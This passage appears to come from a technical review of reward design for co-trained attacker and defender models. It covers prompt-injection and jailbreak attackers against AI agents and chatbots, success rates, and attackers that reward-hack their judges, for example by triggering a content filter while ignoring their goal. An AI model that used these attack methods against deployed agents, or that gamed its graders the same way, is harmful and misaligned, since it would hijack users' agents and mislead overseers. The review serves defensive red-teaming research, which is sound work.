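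| Blatant | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.35 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Faint | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.15 | 0.125 |

The blatant attack has the highest reward until the weight $w$ reaches $0.8$, where $1.0 - 0.9w = 0.6 - 0.4w$. The moderate attack is then best until $w \approx 1.14$, where $0.6 - 0.4w = 0.2 - 0.05w$, and the faint attack is best after that. Above $w = 4$ even the faint attack has a negative reward, so the attacker does best by not attacking.

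Developers can therefore produce three kinds of test case by varying $w$ and training a separate attacker at each setting. They could easily miss one, though. The moderate attack is best only when $w$ is between 0.8 and 1.14, so training only at 0.5 and 1.5 would not produce it. Some attacks aren't the best choice at any setting. If the moderate attack had an effect of 0.5, the best choice would switch directly from blatant to faint at $w \approx 0.94$. The moderate attack could still be worth defending against, and developers could find it by capping the chance of detection at 40% and rewarding only the effect.

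The same trade-off appears in experiments outside reinforcement learning. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) describes an optimiser that alters rows of a data table until a classifier misclassifies them. Its weight multiplies success instead of the penalty, so raising it makes the attacks more aggressive. Lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.5 cut the success rate from 67% to 52% and the size of the alterations from 0.85 to 0.45. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar setting for attacks on a reinforcement-learning agent, where values near 1 give mild attacks and lower values give more aggressive ones.

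A penalty can also help the attacker. *POLAR* (2025) trains an attacker to plant hidden behaviour in a model that many parties train together, and penalises it for tampering with more of the model's layers. With little or no penalty, the attacker changed layers it didn't need, and the attack was easier to notice and only moderately effective. A penalty weight of 10 gave the best balance among the four values tested, which ranged from 0 to 20. Too large a penalty made the attack much weaker.

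### The false-alarm cost and the detector's threshold

For a detector, the most important setting is the cost of a false alarm relative to the value of a catch. Suppose the detector earns $b$ for catching an attack, loses $c$ for a false alarm, and gets nothing for letting an input through. If an input has probability $p$ of being an attack, flagging it earns $pb - (1-p)c$ on average. Flagging is worthwhile when this is above zero, or

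$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If the penalty for a false alarm is nine times the reward for catching an attack, the detector should flag only inputs with more than a 90% chance of being attacks. The threshold drops to 10% if the reward is nine times the penalty. Doubling both the reward and the penalty doesn't change the threshold.

Many reward functions also penalise a miss by some amount $m$ and reward the detector by $g$ for correctly passing a harmless input. The threshold then becomes $(c+g)/(b+m+c+g)$. Rewarding catches and penalising misses have the same effect on the threshold, because $b$ and $m$ appear in it only as a sum. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the general result, warns that people often measure different outcomes from different baselines, and recommends measuring every outcome from the position before the decision.

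Elkan's credit card example shows how the threshold can vary between inputs. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page from the documentation of a machine-learning library, adds that this shortcut needs a calibrated model and representative data. In a calibrated model, about a fifth of the inputs that get a 20% chance of being attacks really are attacks. A trained attacker breaks both conditions, since it searches for attacks that the detector scores too low. After enough training, most inputs with a score of 5% could be attacks,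 and a threshold that was right for ordinary traffic would let them all through.

The mix of training examples acts as another weight. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the best classifier depends only on the ratio of two products, each a class's frequency times the penalty for misclassifying it. Doubling the ratio of attacks to harmless inputs has the same effect as doubling the penalty for missing an attack. Suppose a detector trains on equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, with equal rewards for classifying each correctly, and learns this mix perfectly. If only 1% of real inputs are attacks, it will flag any input with more than a 1% chance of being one, as if catching one attack were worth 99 false alarms.

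Elkan advises training standard classifiers on the data as they are and working out the threshold afterwards. Developers can do this with any detector that produces a usable score. A language model that answers or refuses has no threshold to adjust, so its rewards and training data have to set the balance between safety and helpfulness.

In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a detector to find tampered readings in electricity-demand data. The detector was rewarded for preventing forecasting errors and penalized for misses, false alarms and using slower checks. It caught 96.2% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.2%, while an ordinary supervised network with the same inputs caught 94.8% with a false positive rate of 3.4%. It also had a lower combined penalty for misses, false alarms and delay (0.059 compared with 0.080), though it had an advantage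 on this measure because its reward contained the same penalties. The attacks came from two existing methods and didn't adapt to the detector, so the result supports this way of training a detector but doesn't test it against an opponent that learns.

### An early power-grid design (2024)

Two designs from before 2025 show clearly how rewards shape both sides, though they are now mainly of historical interest because they used small networks in simulations. In *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection* (Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly, 2024), the attacker tampers with the settings of smart inverters, which connect sources such as solar panels to the grid and help keep its frequency stable. The detector has to identify which of ten points in the grid is under attack, or report that none is.

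The simulation lasts five seconds and has 500 steps, with a check by the detector every six steps. The attacker's reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -0.1 & \text{if a check finds the attacked point} \\ 0.1 \sum_i \left(|\omega_{i,t}| - |\omega^{\text{ref}}_{i,t}|\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\omega_{i,t}$ is the frequency deviation at point $i$, and $\omega^{\text{ref}}_{i,t}$ is what it would have been without the attack. The attacker is rewarded for disturbing the grid, but if the detector finds it, it loses that step's reward and receives a penalty. The detector's reward is 0.1 for a correct answer and -0.1 for a wrong one, so misses and false alarms are penalized equally.

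The penalty is mild. Trained attackers earned an average of about 43 points of disturbance reward per run, or 0.09 per step, and would lose only about a third of their total even if all 83 checks found the attack. This may be why the attackers kept causing large disturbances even though the detectors often located them. Over five training runs, the co-trained detectors were right at 63% to 77% of checks, compared with 36% to 61% for a detector trained beforehand on synthetic attacks.

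Chen and colleagues then started co-training from the detector that had already learned the synthetic attacks. The reward stayed the same, but the attackers moved to fainter attacks, and their average disturbance to the grid fell from about 43 to 20. A stronger detector raises the chance of detection, which pushes the attacker in the same direction as a larger $w$. The new detectors were right at only 33% to 46% of checks, so they would look worse on accuracy alone, even though the disturbance fell by more than half.

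The detectors also had trouble with attacks that their opponents seldom used. Chen and colleagues tested the most disruptive strategy, a constant attack on one point. A detector co-trained from scratch did worse on it than the one trained on synthetic attacks, except at the point its own attacker had often targeted. Starting co-training from the pre-trained detector fixed this. Constant attacks are easy to locate, so an attacker that loses reward when detected is likely to avoid them, which leaves the detector few examples to learn from. Developers who use a detection penalty should keep some blatant attacks in the training data.

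### CyberMARL and its sudden transition (2021)

*Fixed Points in Cyber Space* (Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues, 2021) describes the other early design, CyberMARL. Its detector classifies network traffic as harmless or as part of a botnet, a group of machines under an attacker's control. The attacker alters the measured features of malicious traffic and earns 1 if the detector classifies it as harmless and 0 otherwise. The detector earns 1 for each correct classification and 0 for each mistake.

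Schroeder de Witt and colleagues first tested the attacker against a frozen classifier and limited how far it could change the traffic, measured on a common scale for all features. The attacker succeeded in 0.84% of attempts with a limit of 0.001, 14.9% with 0.01 and 97.1% with 0.1. They argue that real attackers can often make large changes with almost no effort, for example by encrypting their traffic or switching protocols, whereas many attack methods are designed to make the smallest change that works. If they are right, penalizing the attacker for larger changes makes the detector look stronger than it is.

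In the co-training experiment, the parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control which examples the detector trains on, not how its reward is weighted. With probability $\alpha$ it gets a stored attack that worked earlier, with probability $\beta$ it gets harmless traffic, and otherwise it gets a sample from the ordinary data. The parameters still affect the detector much as reward weights would, because changing the training mix shifts the balance between misses and false alarms.

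With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the attacker soon learned to fool the detector reliably, but then its reward suddenly collapsed. The detector recovered briefly before its reward settled at around 0.4. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that continued training on past attacks triggered the attacker's collapse, and that an unstable starting point may explain the detector's decline. They could not explain why the detector's reward settled at around 0.4.

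The detector ended up earning less than the 0.5 it would have earned by guessing at random, while the attacker earned nothing. The attacker's reward alone was therefore not enough to tell whether the detector had become accurate. This was one case study, so it doesn't show how common such transitions are.

### When one side's gain is not the other's loss

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (Shahid, Ishum and colleagues, 2025) describes its simulated network game as zero-sum, but the payoffs it lists do not always sum to zero. The attacker gains 100 for a successful break-in, loses 80 for hitting a trap and loses 8 for changing its address. The defender gains 100 for a successful defence and loses 8 for blocking a normal request, but the attacker gains nothing when this happens.

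With these rewards, and ignoring the small penalties, attacking is worthwhile if the chance of hitting a trap is below 100/180, or about 56%. The defender also loses 8 for limiting traffic from one address and 40 for closing a port, which cuts off everyone using that service. If a mistake blocks one normal request, limiting an address is worthwhile above a 15% chance of attack and closing a port above 44%. A larger penalty for closing a port would make the defender wait for stronger evidence.

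An attacker can learn the wrong goal if its reward is the defender's loss. In the simulated networks of *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026), an attacker trained this way lowered the defender's reward but reached its own objective less often than attackers whose reward tracked progress towards that objective. Separate rewards can still set the attacker and defender against each other. In *Trident* (2026), the attacker has its own rule-based reward, and the defender's reward fell as the attacker's rose, with correlations of −0.87 to −0.94 in one test environment. The defenders in both studies protect a network by acting on it, so these results don't directly concern detectors.

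CoER is a more recent design with separate rewards, from Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*. The defender is an AI agent that does tasks such as shopping or booking travel. The attacker uses indirect prompt injection, through the text that the agent's tools return, and can try several times within one task, adjusting to what the agent does. Automatic checks decide whether the attack worked and whether the agent finished its task. The defender's reward is

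$$R_D = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{if it finishes the task and the attack fails} \\ -0.2 & \text{if the task and the attack both fail} \\ -1.0 & \text{if the attack succeeds} \end{cases}$$

The attacker earns 1 for a successful attack. If the attack fails, it earns 0.05 as long as every attempt had a valid format, and 0 otherwise. It earns nothing extra for stopping the agent from finishing its task. If its reward were the negative of the defender's, it would earn 0.2 for this, and might learn to disrupt tasks instead of taking control of the agent.

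Let $S$ be the share of tasks that the agent completes safely and $A$ the attack success rate, here the share of test cases in which the attack works. The remaining share, $1-S-A$, consists of safe failures. The average reward is then

$$S - 0.2(1-S-A) - A = 1.2S - 0.8A - 0.2$$

Raising the safe completion rate by one percentage point increases the average reward one and a half times as much as lowering the attack success rate by one point, so the reward strongly discourages giving up. Suppose the agent can either abandon a task or continue with a chance $q$ of compromise, finishing safely otherwise. Abandoning gives a reward of −0.2, and continuing gives $1-2q$ on average, so continuing is better until $q$ reaches 60%. To make the agent stop at a 10% risk, the penalty for compromise would have to be 11 instead of 1. A good agent can often avoid this choice by ignoring the planted instructions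 and completing the task, which is the behaviour the reward is meant to teach.

In tests on 1,187 cases, co-training with this reward lowered the attack success rate from 41.3% to 25.8% and raised safe completion from 39.6% to 54.8%. Zhang and colleagues then trained the agent to imitate stronger models that had completed tasks safely while under attack. Attack success fell to 0.2% and safe completion rose to 76.2%, so most of the safety improvement came after the reinforcement learning.

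Co-training still contributed to the final result. When the researchers gave the original agent the same kind of demonstrations, attacks on it succeeded 6.0% of the time, compared with 0.25% for the co-trained agent. The co-trained attackers also made the demonstrations more useful. When the researchers collected demonstrations under fixed attacks instead, attacks on the co-trained agent succeeded 9.0% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a better reward could reduce the need for stronger models as teachers.

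### Binary and graded rewards

CoER's attacker has an almost binary reward, so most of its early attempts would earn little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore first trained it on 3,995 successful attack conversations. A graded reward is another solution, because GRPO can then learn even from a group in which every attack fails. If four failed attacks score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, for example, GRPO reinforces the last one, which came closest to succeeding.

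Binary rewards are easier to check. In *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025), the defender is a model that answers questions about images and text. It earns 1 if its choice to refuse or answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, so wrongly refusing and wrongly answering are treated the same. A reply counts as a refusal if it matches a list of common refusal phrases, which avoids the inconsistency of a learned judge. A useless answer to a harmless question earns the same reward as a good one.

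AdvGRPO, the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, uses graded rewards throughout. GPT-4.1 judges each of the defender's replies from 0 to 10 on how well it matches the attacker's goal ($a$), how harmful it is ($h$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The attack reward is

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{a\,(h+d)}{200}$$

A reply with scores of 8, 5 and 6 gives 8 × (5 + 6)/200 = 0.44. Because the relevance score $a$ multiplies the sum of the other two, an off-topic reply gives the attacker no reward, however detailed it is. But a fully relevant and detailed reply with no harmful content still gives the attacker 0.5. The defender, a language model that answers the requests, gets $1-\mathcal{A}$ on harmful requests, so it gets 0.5 for the same reply and 1 for a plain refusal. On harmless requests, its reward is the product of relevance and detail, divided by 100.

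The attacker gets a second reward for the quality of its message, based on whether the message keeps to the original goal, follows the assigned strategy and reads coherently. Attackers that write out their reasoning before the message get a third reward, which drops to zero if the reasoning leads them to abandon the task. The attack reward has a weight of 1, and each of the others has a weight of 0.5.

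AdvGRPO normalises each reward separately before combining them. Suppose four attempts have attack rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and message rewards of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. Adding the attack reward to half of the message reward gives 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The fourth attempt scores higher than the first, even though it made no progress towards harm, because the message rewards vary more than the attack rewards. Normalising each reward within the group turns every value into 1 or −1, and the weighted sums become 0.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −0.5. The first attempt now scores higher than the fourth because the attack reward has the larger weight.

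But normalising also magnifies tiny differences. If four attempts score 0.01, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets the same advantage as if it had scored 1. A small inconsistency in the judge's scoring can then affect training as much as a real success.

### What the AdvGRPO curriculum and rewards achieved

The attacker first learns to write single messages, then to hold conversations in which it sees each reply before writing the next message. Each message in a conversation gets its own attack reward, because a single final score wouldn't show which message helped. In tests against GPT-4.1, an attacker based on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 79.5% of HarmBench requests with single messages, up from 33.0% before training. In conversations, the rate rose from 60.0% to 91.0%. A separate classifier scored these tests, so the gain doesn't depend only on the judge that supplied the rewards.

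Co-training starts from the single-message attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed this starting point and other parts of the method, one at a time, to test how much each mattered. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against each resulting defender, with the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
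| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| Rewards added without separate normalisation | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 |
| Sides alternate every step instead of every ten | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
| Attacker starts untrained | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |

The full method has the lowest average in every column, but with three runs and such large variation, most of the differences could be chance. The results are consistent with a defender learning more from a capable attacker. In another comparison, replacing a 7B attacker with a 14B one lowered the defender's WildJailbreak rate from 31.7% to 21.2%. But the defender also answered fewer harmless prompts that resembled attacks (88.8%, down from 95.6%), so part of the gain may come from refusing more often.

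Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried to encourage variety with a bonus for less predictable wording. The attacks became somewhat more varied, but the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%, and most attacks still presented the harmful request as fiction or professional work. A larger bonus made the attacker write nonsense. The bonus acted on individual tokens, so the attacker could earn it just by changing the wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies instead.

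### Choosing the weights

Developers usually set the weights by judgement, as they did in *Trident*, but they can also infer them from real attacks. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a model that imitates real fraudulent payments and sets all reward weights to zero. It then adjusts the weights according to how the model's payments differ from the real ones, trains the model on the new reward, and repeats. The finished model generates synthetic fraud for training detectors. This method bases the attacker's reward on what fraudsters have done, but they were responding to the detectors of their time. If those detectors made large payments risky, the inferred reward may favour small ones even where a new detector would miss the large ones.

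## What makes a generated test case valid, hard and new

Attackers mostly earn their reward for getting past the defender, but that alone doesn't make an attack a useful test case. A useful case is valid, hard and new. It is valid if it is a real instance of what the defender should catch, hard if a particular detector misses it at a particular threshold, and new if it differs from the cases the developers already have.

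Suppose a company trains an attacker to get bank account numbers past a detector that screens outgoing messages. Each message in the table fails on only one property.

| Message | Valid | Gets past the detector | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual message that contains no account number | no | yes | yes |
| An account number in plain digits, in an unfamiliar type of document | yes | no | yes |
| A disguise the company has already seen, with a different account number | yes | yes | no |

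A reward for evasion scores the first and third messages as highly as a useful case. They are also easier to produce, since leaving the number out always evades detection, and reusing a proven disguise usually does. Successful attacks can therefore increase quickly while useful ones hardly increase.

### Validity and the personal-data detector

A person or a program other than the detector has to check whether a case is valid, because the case tests the detector's own judgement. Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia studied what happens when this check goes wrong.

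In each round of the bank's training loop, a goal generator proposes four attack goals with criteria for success, and the attacker writes twelve attacks for each. The bank's system processes the 48 attacks, and a scorer rates each outcome's compliance $c$ from 0 (complete violation) to 1 (full compliance). The program discards failed measurements and near-duplicates, updates the attacker once on the rest, and uses the new version in the next round. The reported runs lasted 50 rounds.

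The attacker's reward is $r = 1 - c$, and an attack counts as a success if $c$ is below 0.25. A reply with a score of 0.4 earns a reward of 0.6 without counting as a success, so the attacker can learn from attempts that came close. If the system returns an empty reply or the scorer's output is unreadable, the program sets $c$ to 1 and leaves the attempt out of the update, so a crash can't earn a reward.

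The advantage is the usual group-relative one with a small addition:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + 0.1}$$

When the rewards are 0.01, 0, 0 and 0, the extra 0.1 lowers the first attempt's advantage from 1.73 to about 0.07, so a trivial difference no longer counts as much as a real success.

In one of the bank's tasks, the attacker must write a text containing a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, that the detector fails to notice. The attacker can cheat by leaving the number out or changing a digit. The bank's reward program already gives no credit unless the text contains the exact value. But this check also rejects numbers disguised with unusual characters or separators that a person could still read, and those are the cases the detector most needs in training.

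The bank's researchers compared several more flexible checks. One turns the text into an image, reads it with the character-recognition model GLM-OCR, and searches the transcript. The others are Opus 4.8, a general language model from Anthropic, and Jev, a commercial model that returns decisions instead of writing text. The researchers also had archived judgements from an earlier language-model verifier. They used 800 queries on texts the attacker wrote and 1,200 on texts adapted from a public collection. The table shows how often each verifier made each of the two possible mistakes, in percent.

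| Verifier | Attacker's texts: data present but missed | Attacker's texts: data absent but accepted | Public texts: data present but missed | Public texts: data absent but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived language model | 11.0 | 13.5 | not tested | not tested |
| GLM-OCR and search | 19.0 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Jev | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Jev and Opus are too close to rank on accuracy, but Jev took a median of 0.18 seconds per query and Opus 3.6.

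Small differences between verifiers matter because an attack that omits the data always gets past a detector that works properly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks omit the data, and 5% of the other 900 evade the detector. Without a verifier, the attacker appears to succeed 145 times, but 100 of those successes are false. At the error rates for the attacker's texts, the archived verifier would leave 54 apparent successes, about 14 of them false, and Jev would leave 46, two or three of them false.

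The share of false successes also depends on what the attacker has learned. If training raised omissions to 900 in 1,000, Jev would let through more than 20 of them, alongside only about five real successes. A verifier that is accurate enough at the start of training may therefore not be later.

### Credit for the wrong violation

A scorer can also credit a real violation to the wrong goal. Suppose the goal is to make a bank's chatbot recommend a particular share, and the chatbot reveals a customer's phone number instead. The bank would want to know about the leak, but the attack doesn't show whether the chatbot gives investment advice.

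The bank's scorers receive the goal and its success criterion, and they are supposed to reject violations of any other kind. Opus 4.8 still accepted some. The researchers picked out 274 credited successes where the judge's written explanation didn't seem to fit the goal. One researcher reviewed them by hand and found that none had achieved its goal. Because the researchers selected suspicious cases, the number doesn't show how common the mistake is.

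Jev rejected 223 of the 274, or 81%, partly because it is strict in general. On a wider set of recorded conversations, it accepted only 66.5% of the violations that Opus had credited. But it rejected false successes much more often than credited successes overall, so it seems able to tell them apart. A training loop that used Jev at this setting would probably lose some real successes.

The researchers also tested two models that can run on the bank's own computers. Laya, a small model with 421 million parameters, agreed with Opus on 52.7% of conversation turns before training on Opus's labels and 92.3% afterwards. CLM-8B agreed on 69.3% without such training, and Jev agreed on 80.3%. These percentages can't be used to rank the models because the mix of turns differed. The published precision and recall figures imply that Opus had credited a violation in about 57% of the turns used for Jev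 and CLM-8B, but only about 21% of those used for Laya.

Agreement with Opus is also the wrong target if Opus makes mistakes, since a model trained on its labels can learn to repeat them. The researchers didn't report how Laya or CLM-8B handled the 274 false successes.

All of these comparisons used recorded material. The bank's researchers did not test replacing the judge during training, so they don't know whether a more accurate judge would have produced a better attacker. They also point out that the goal generator may keep proposing a goal that earns false credit, because the program removes near-duplicate attacks but doesn't stop goals from repeating.

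### When a simple program is the judge

A fixed program can judge more consistently than a language model, but an attacker can learn exactly what the program checks for. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, based on work at NVIDIA. Their judges were detectors from garak, an open-source tool that probes language models for weaknesses. Each detector checks a model's replies for a particular kind of bad output, often by matching text patterns. The defender was a language model that answers requests.

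In early experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker on one goal at a time and took the reward directly from the garak detector for that goal. The attacks were usually simpler than those from their later method, and the attacker exploited flaws in the reward more often. For example, one goal was to make the model output control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal. The detector counted any control code, so the attacker could succeed with codes that only change the colour of text.

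In the later method, a large language model reads a description of each goal and writes specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging replies. Another language model applies the rubric during training. The attacker, based on Qwen3-8B, receives a reward of -0.2 for output that contains no readable attack, 0 for an attack that fails, and 1 for one that succeeds.

Padmakumar and colleagues saw few signs of reward hacking with this method and suggest that the detailed prompts and varied rubrics helped. The early experiments also used far fewer goals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge.

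The best version of the attacker, chosen on validation data, succeeded 85% of the time on the 15 kinds of goal it had trained on, up from 34% before training. On six unfamiliar goals, the rate rose from 21% to 29%, and a version trained against a different model reached 38%. The garak detectors that judged the unfamiliar goals were not used in this training, so the improvement can't come from learning their flaws. The gains were much smaller than on the familiar goals, but both the goals and the judges changed, and the results don't show how much each contributed to the difference.

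The detector can also miss real successes if it checks for a different goal from the one the attacker is pursuing. On some unfamiliar goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero because the model that expanded the goal descriptions had changed their details. Developers should therefore investigate a success rate of zero as carefully as a suspiciously high one.

### Hardness depends on the defender

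Whether a detector misses a message depends on the detector's threshold, and retraining can change the message's score. A test case is therefore hard only relative to a specific detector version and threshold.

Most detectors give the same input the same score every time, so a stored attack always gets through or never does. The number of attempts measures the effort it took to find the attack, which depends on the attacker as well as the detector. A language model may answer the same message differently each time, so developers also need to know how often a stored attack works when they repeat it.

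In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker, Slingshot, that has no tools of its own. It talks to an AI agent that has tools and tries to get it to do something it would normally refuse to do, so the defender is an agent rather than a detector. An attack succeeds only if the simulated environment confirms that the agent carried out the required actions or leaked the required information. To guide training, a language model also scored the quality of each attempt, but these scores didn't affect the success count.

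The researchers chose 41 difficult tasks for the main test. An untrained attacker had succeeded at each task at least once but in no more than 6 of 100 attempts, and more than 80% of the failures contained an explicit refusal. The agent could therefore probably do these tasks but was refusing to. If it had failed because it was confused, an attacker could improve just by giving clearer instructions. The selection also made the untrained attacker's success rate low by design.

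Slingshot raised the attacker's average success rate per attempt from 1.7% to 67.0% (95% confidence interval 55% to 77%) against the agent it had trained on, which used Qwen2.5-32B. The average number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3.

The second measure leaves out every scenario the attacker never broke. One attacker might always break one scenario in ten and never break the other nine, while another breaks each of the ten on one attempt in five. The first needs one attempt per broken scenario and the second needs about five, so the first scores better. But the second breaks ten times as many scenarios and succeeds on 20% of all attempts instead of 10%.

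Slingshot's figures suggest that it left some tasks unsolved. An average of 1.3 attempts implies a success rate of about 75% or more on the solved tasks, above the 67% average over all 41 tasks. The chance of solving a task within ten attempts rose from 15.0% before training to 80.4% after. This measure counts unsolved tasks as failures, so it better shows how many scenarios the attacker can break in a few attempts.

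Nellessen and Kachman then ran the attacker against other models without further training. The table shows the average success rate per attempt, in percent, for some of these models, which date from 2024 and 2025. The two untrained attackers used the same language model as Slingshot. One had a plain description of the goal, and the other also had advice on strategy.

| Agent's model | Untrained, plain prompt | Untrained, with strategy advice | Slingshot |
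|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (used in training) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1 | 9.5 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7 | 28.3 | 56.0 |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0 | 8.0 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not tested | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The attacks worked less often on every other model, and Slingshot did worse against the last three than the untrained attacker with strategy advice did. Slingshot had learned to write short, forceful messages that resemble system commands. GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku refused at least 99% of its attempts, and Llama 4 Maverick refused about 30%.

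The tasks also varied in difficulty by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with plainly worded attempts 40.7% of the time, so Slingshot's 56.0% was a much smaller improvement on Gemini than on Qwen. Someone who tested only the trained attacker could mistake an easy target for evidence that the attacks transfer well.

Training a model to resist one attack also doesn't make other attacks hard. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with added training against indirect prompt injection, yet Slingshot succeeded against it more than three times as often as against the original. The defence is designed for untrusted text that arrives in a separate input channel, but Slingshot's messages came through the ordinary conversation, so the result doesn't show that it fails against indirect prompt injection.

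### Early rewards for variety

An attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever works. OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* measured this in 2024 with attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker trained only to succeed did so 96% of the time, but its attacks were almost identical, with a diversity score of 0.02. An untrained attacker had a diversity score of 0.24 and succeeded 1% of the time.

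OpenAI's researchers let the attacker make several attempts in a row and rewarded each one for differing from the earlier ones. If $p_T$ is the latest attack and $p_t$ any earlier one in the sequence, the basic reward is

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \text{sim}(p_t, p_T)$$

The function sim compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. Using the maximum means an attack has to differ from the most similar earlier attack, not just from earlier attacks on average.

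Two attacks can use the same trick and still have different embeddings because they ask for different things. The researchers therefore removed the part of each embedding that reflected the attacker's goals and compared what was left, which they called style. They also penalised long attacks, because the attacker had learned to make its attacks look more original by adding arbitrary text. They multiplied the rewards for success, variety and length, so a high score on one could not fully make up for a low score on another.

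The new attacker succeeded 79% of the time according to OpenAI's content filter, and its style diversity rose from 0.05 to 0.48. But on a separate check of whether the reply met the specific goal the attacker had been given, the success rate was only 3%. The attacker had mostly learned to trigger the filter and ignore its goal. Many of the attacks were therefore hard and fairly varied, but not valid for the goals they were supposed to test.

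The researchers also tested an older reward for novelty. It raised the diversity score from 0.02 to 0.08, but people who read the attacks still found them very similar. The researchers warned that an attacker trained against an automatic grader may find weaknesses in the grader instead of the model, and described this as an open problem.

### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Repetition among attacks can also affect a defender trained on them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PIPETTE*, using indirect prompt injection against AI agents. They ran two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 simulated tasks and collected every attack that worked. Against an agent based on Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

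The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the agent on each collection and tested it on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a separate benchmark. They used three kinds of attack not used in training, two of which could make about 250 attempts per task. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with two training methods, reinforcement learning and imitation of the agent's own behaviour when not under attack. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks worked. PIPETTE-Red is the researchers' own attacker.

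| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

In three of the four comparisons, agents trained on PISmith's larger collection were easier to hijack than agents trained on RL-Hammer's. According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026, Help Net Security), the larger collection added copies without adding coverage.

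The evidence for a harmful effect is weaker than this suggests. Only the first comparison shows a big gap, 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and chance could just about explain even that. The other gaps are one or two tasks, and one of them favours PISmith. As Zorz points out, the researchers had also chosen tasks where simple attacks could already succeed against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

Another possible explanation for the big gap is that the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks resisted some attacks simply by getting less done. When nobody was attacking it, it completed only 54.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.8% for the agent trained on PISmith's attacks.

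He and colleagues suspect that both attackers kept reusing a few techniques, such as persuading the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording or how predictable the text was. RL-Hammer could satisfy its variety reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To look past the wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out the details of the task. They converted the descriptions into embeddings and learned a dictionary of basic strategies from them. For a new attack with embedding $x$, the method looks for a combination of known strategies that comes close to it:

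$$\min_{\gamma}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - D\gamma\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\gamma\rVert_1$$

Each column of $D$ is a strategy, and $\gamma$ gives the weight of each one. The first term penalises a poor match, and the second penalises using many strategies. A language model then reads the main strategies in the combination and rates how fully they explain the new attack. The rescaled rating runs from 0 for an unexplained attack to 1 for a fully explained one.

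If an attacker keeps discovering techniques, its dictionary should explain unseen attacks better as training goes on. But RL-Hammer's score on this measure levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two of nine stages. Both attackers kept adding attacks without covering much more of what the agent might face.

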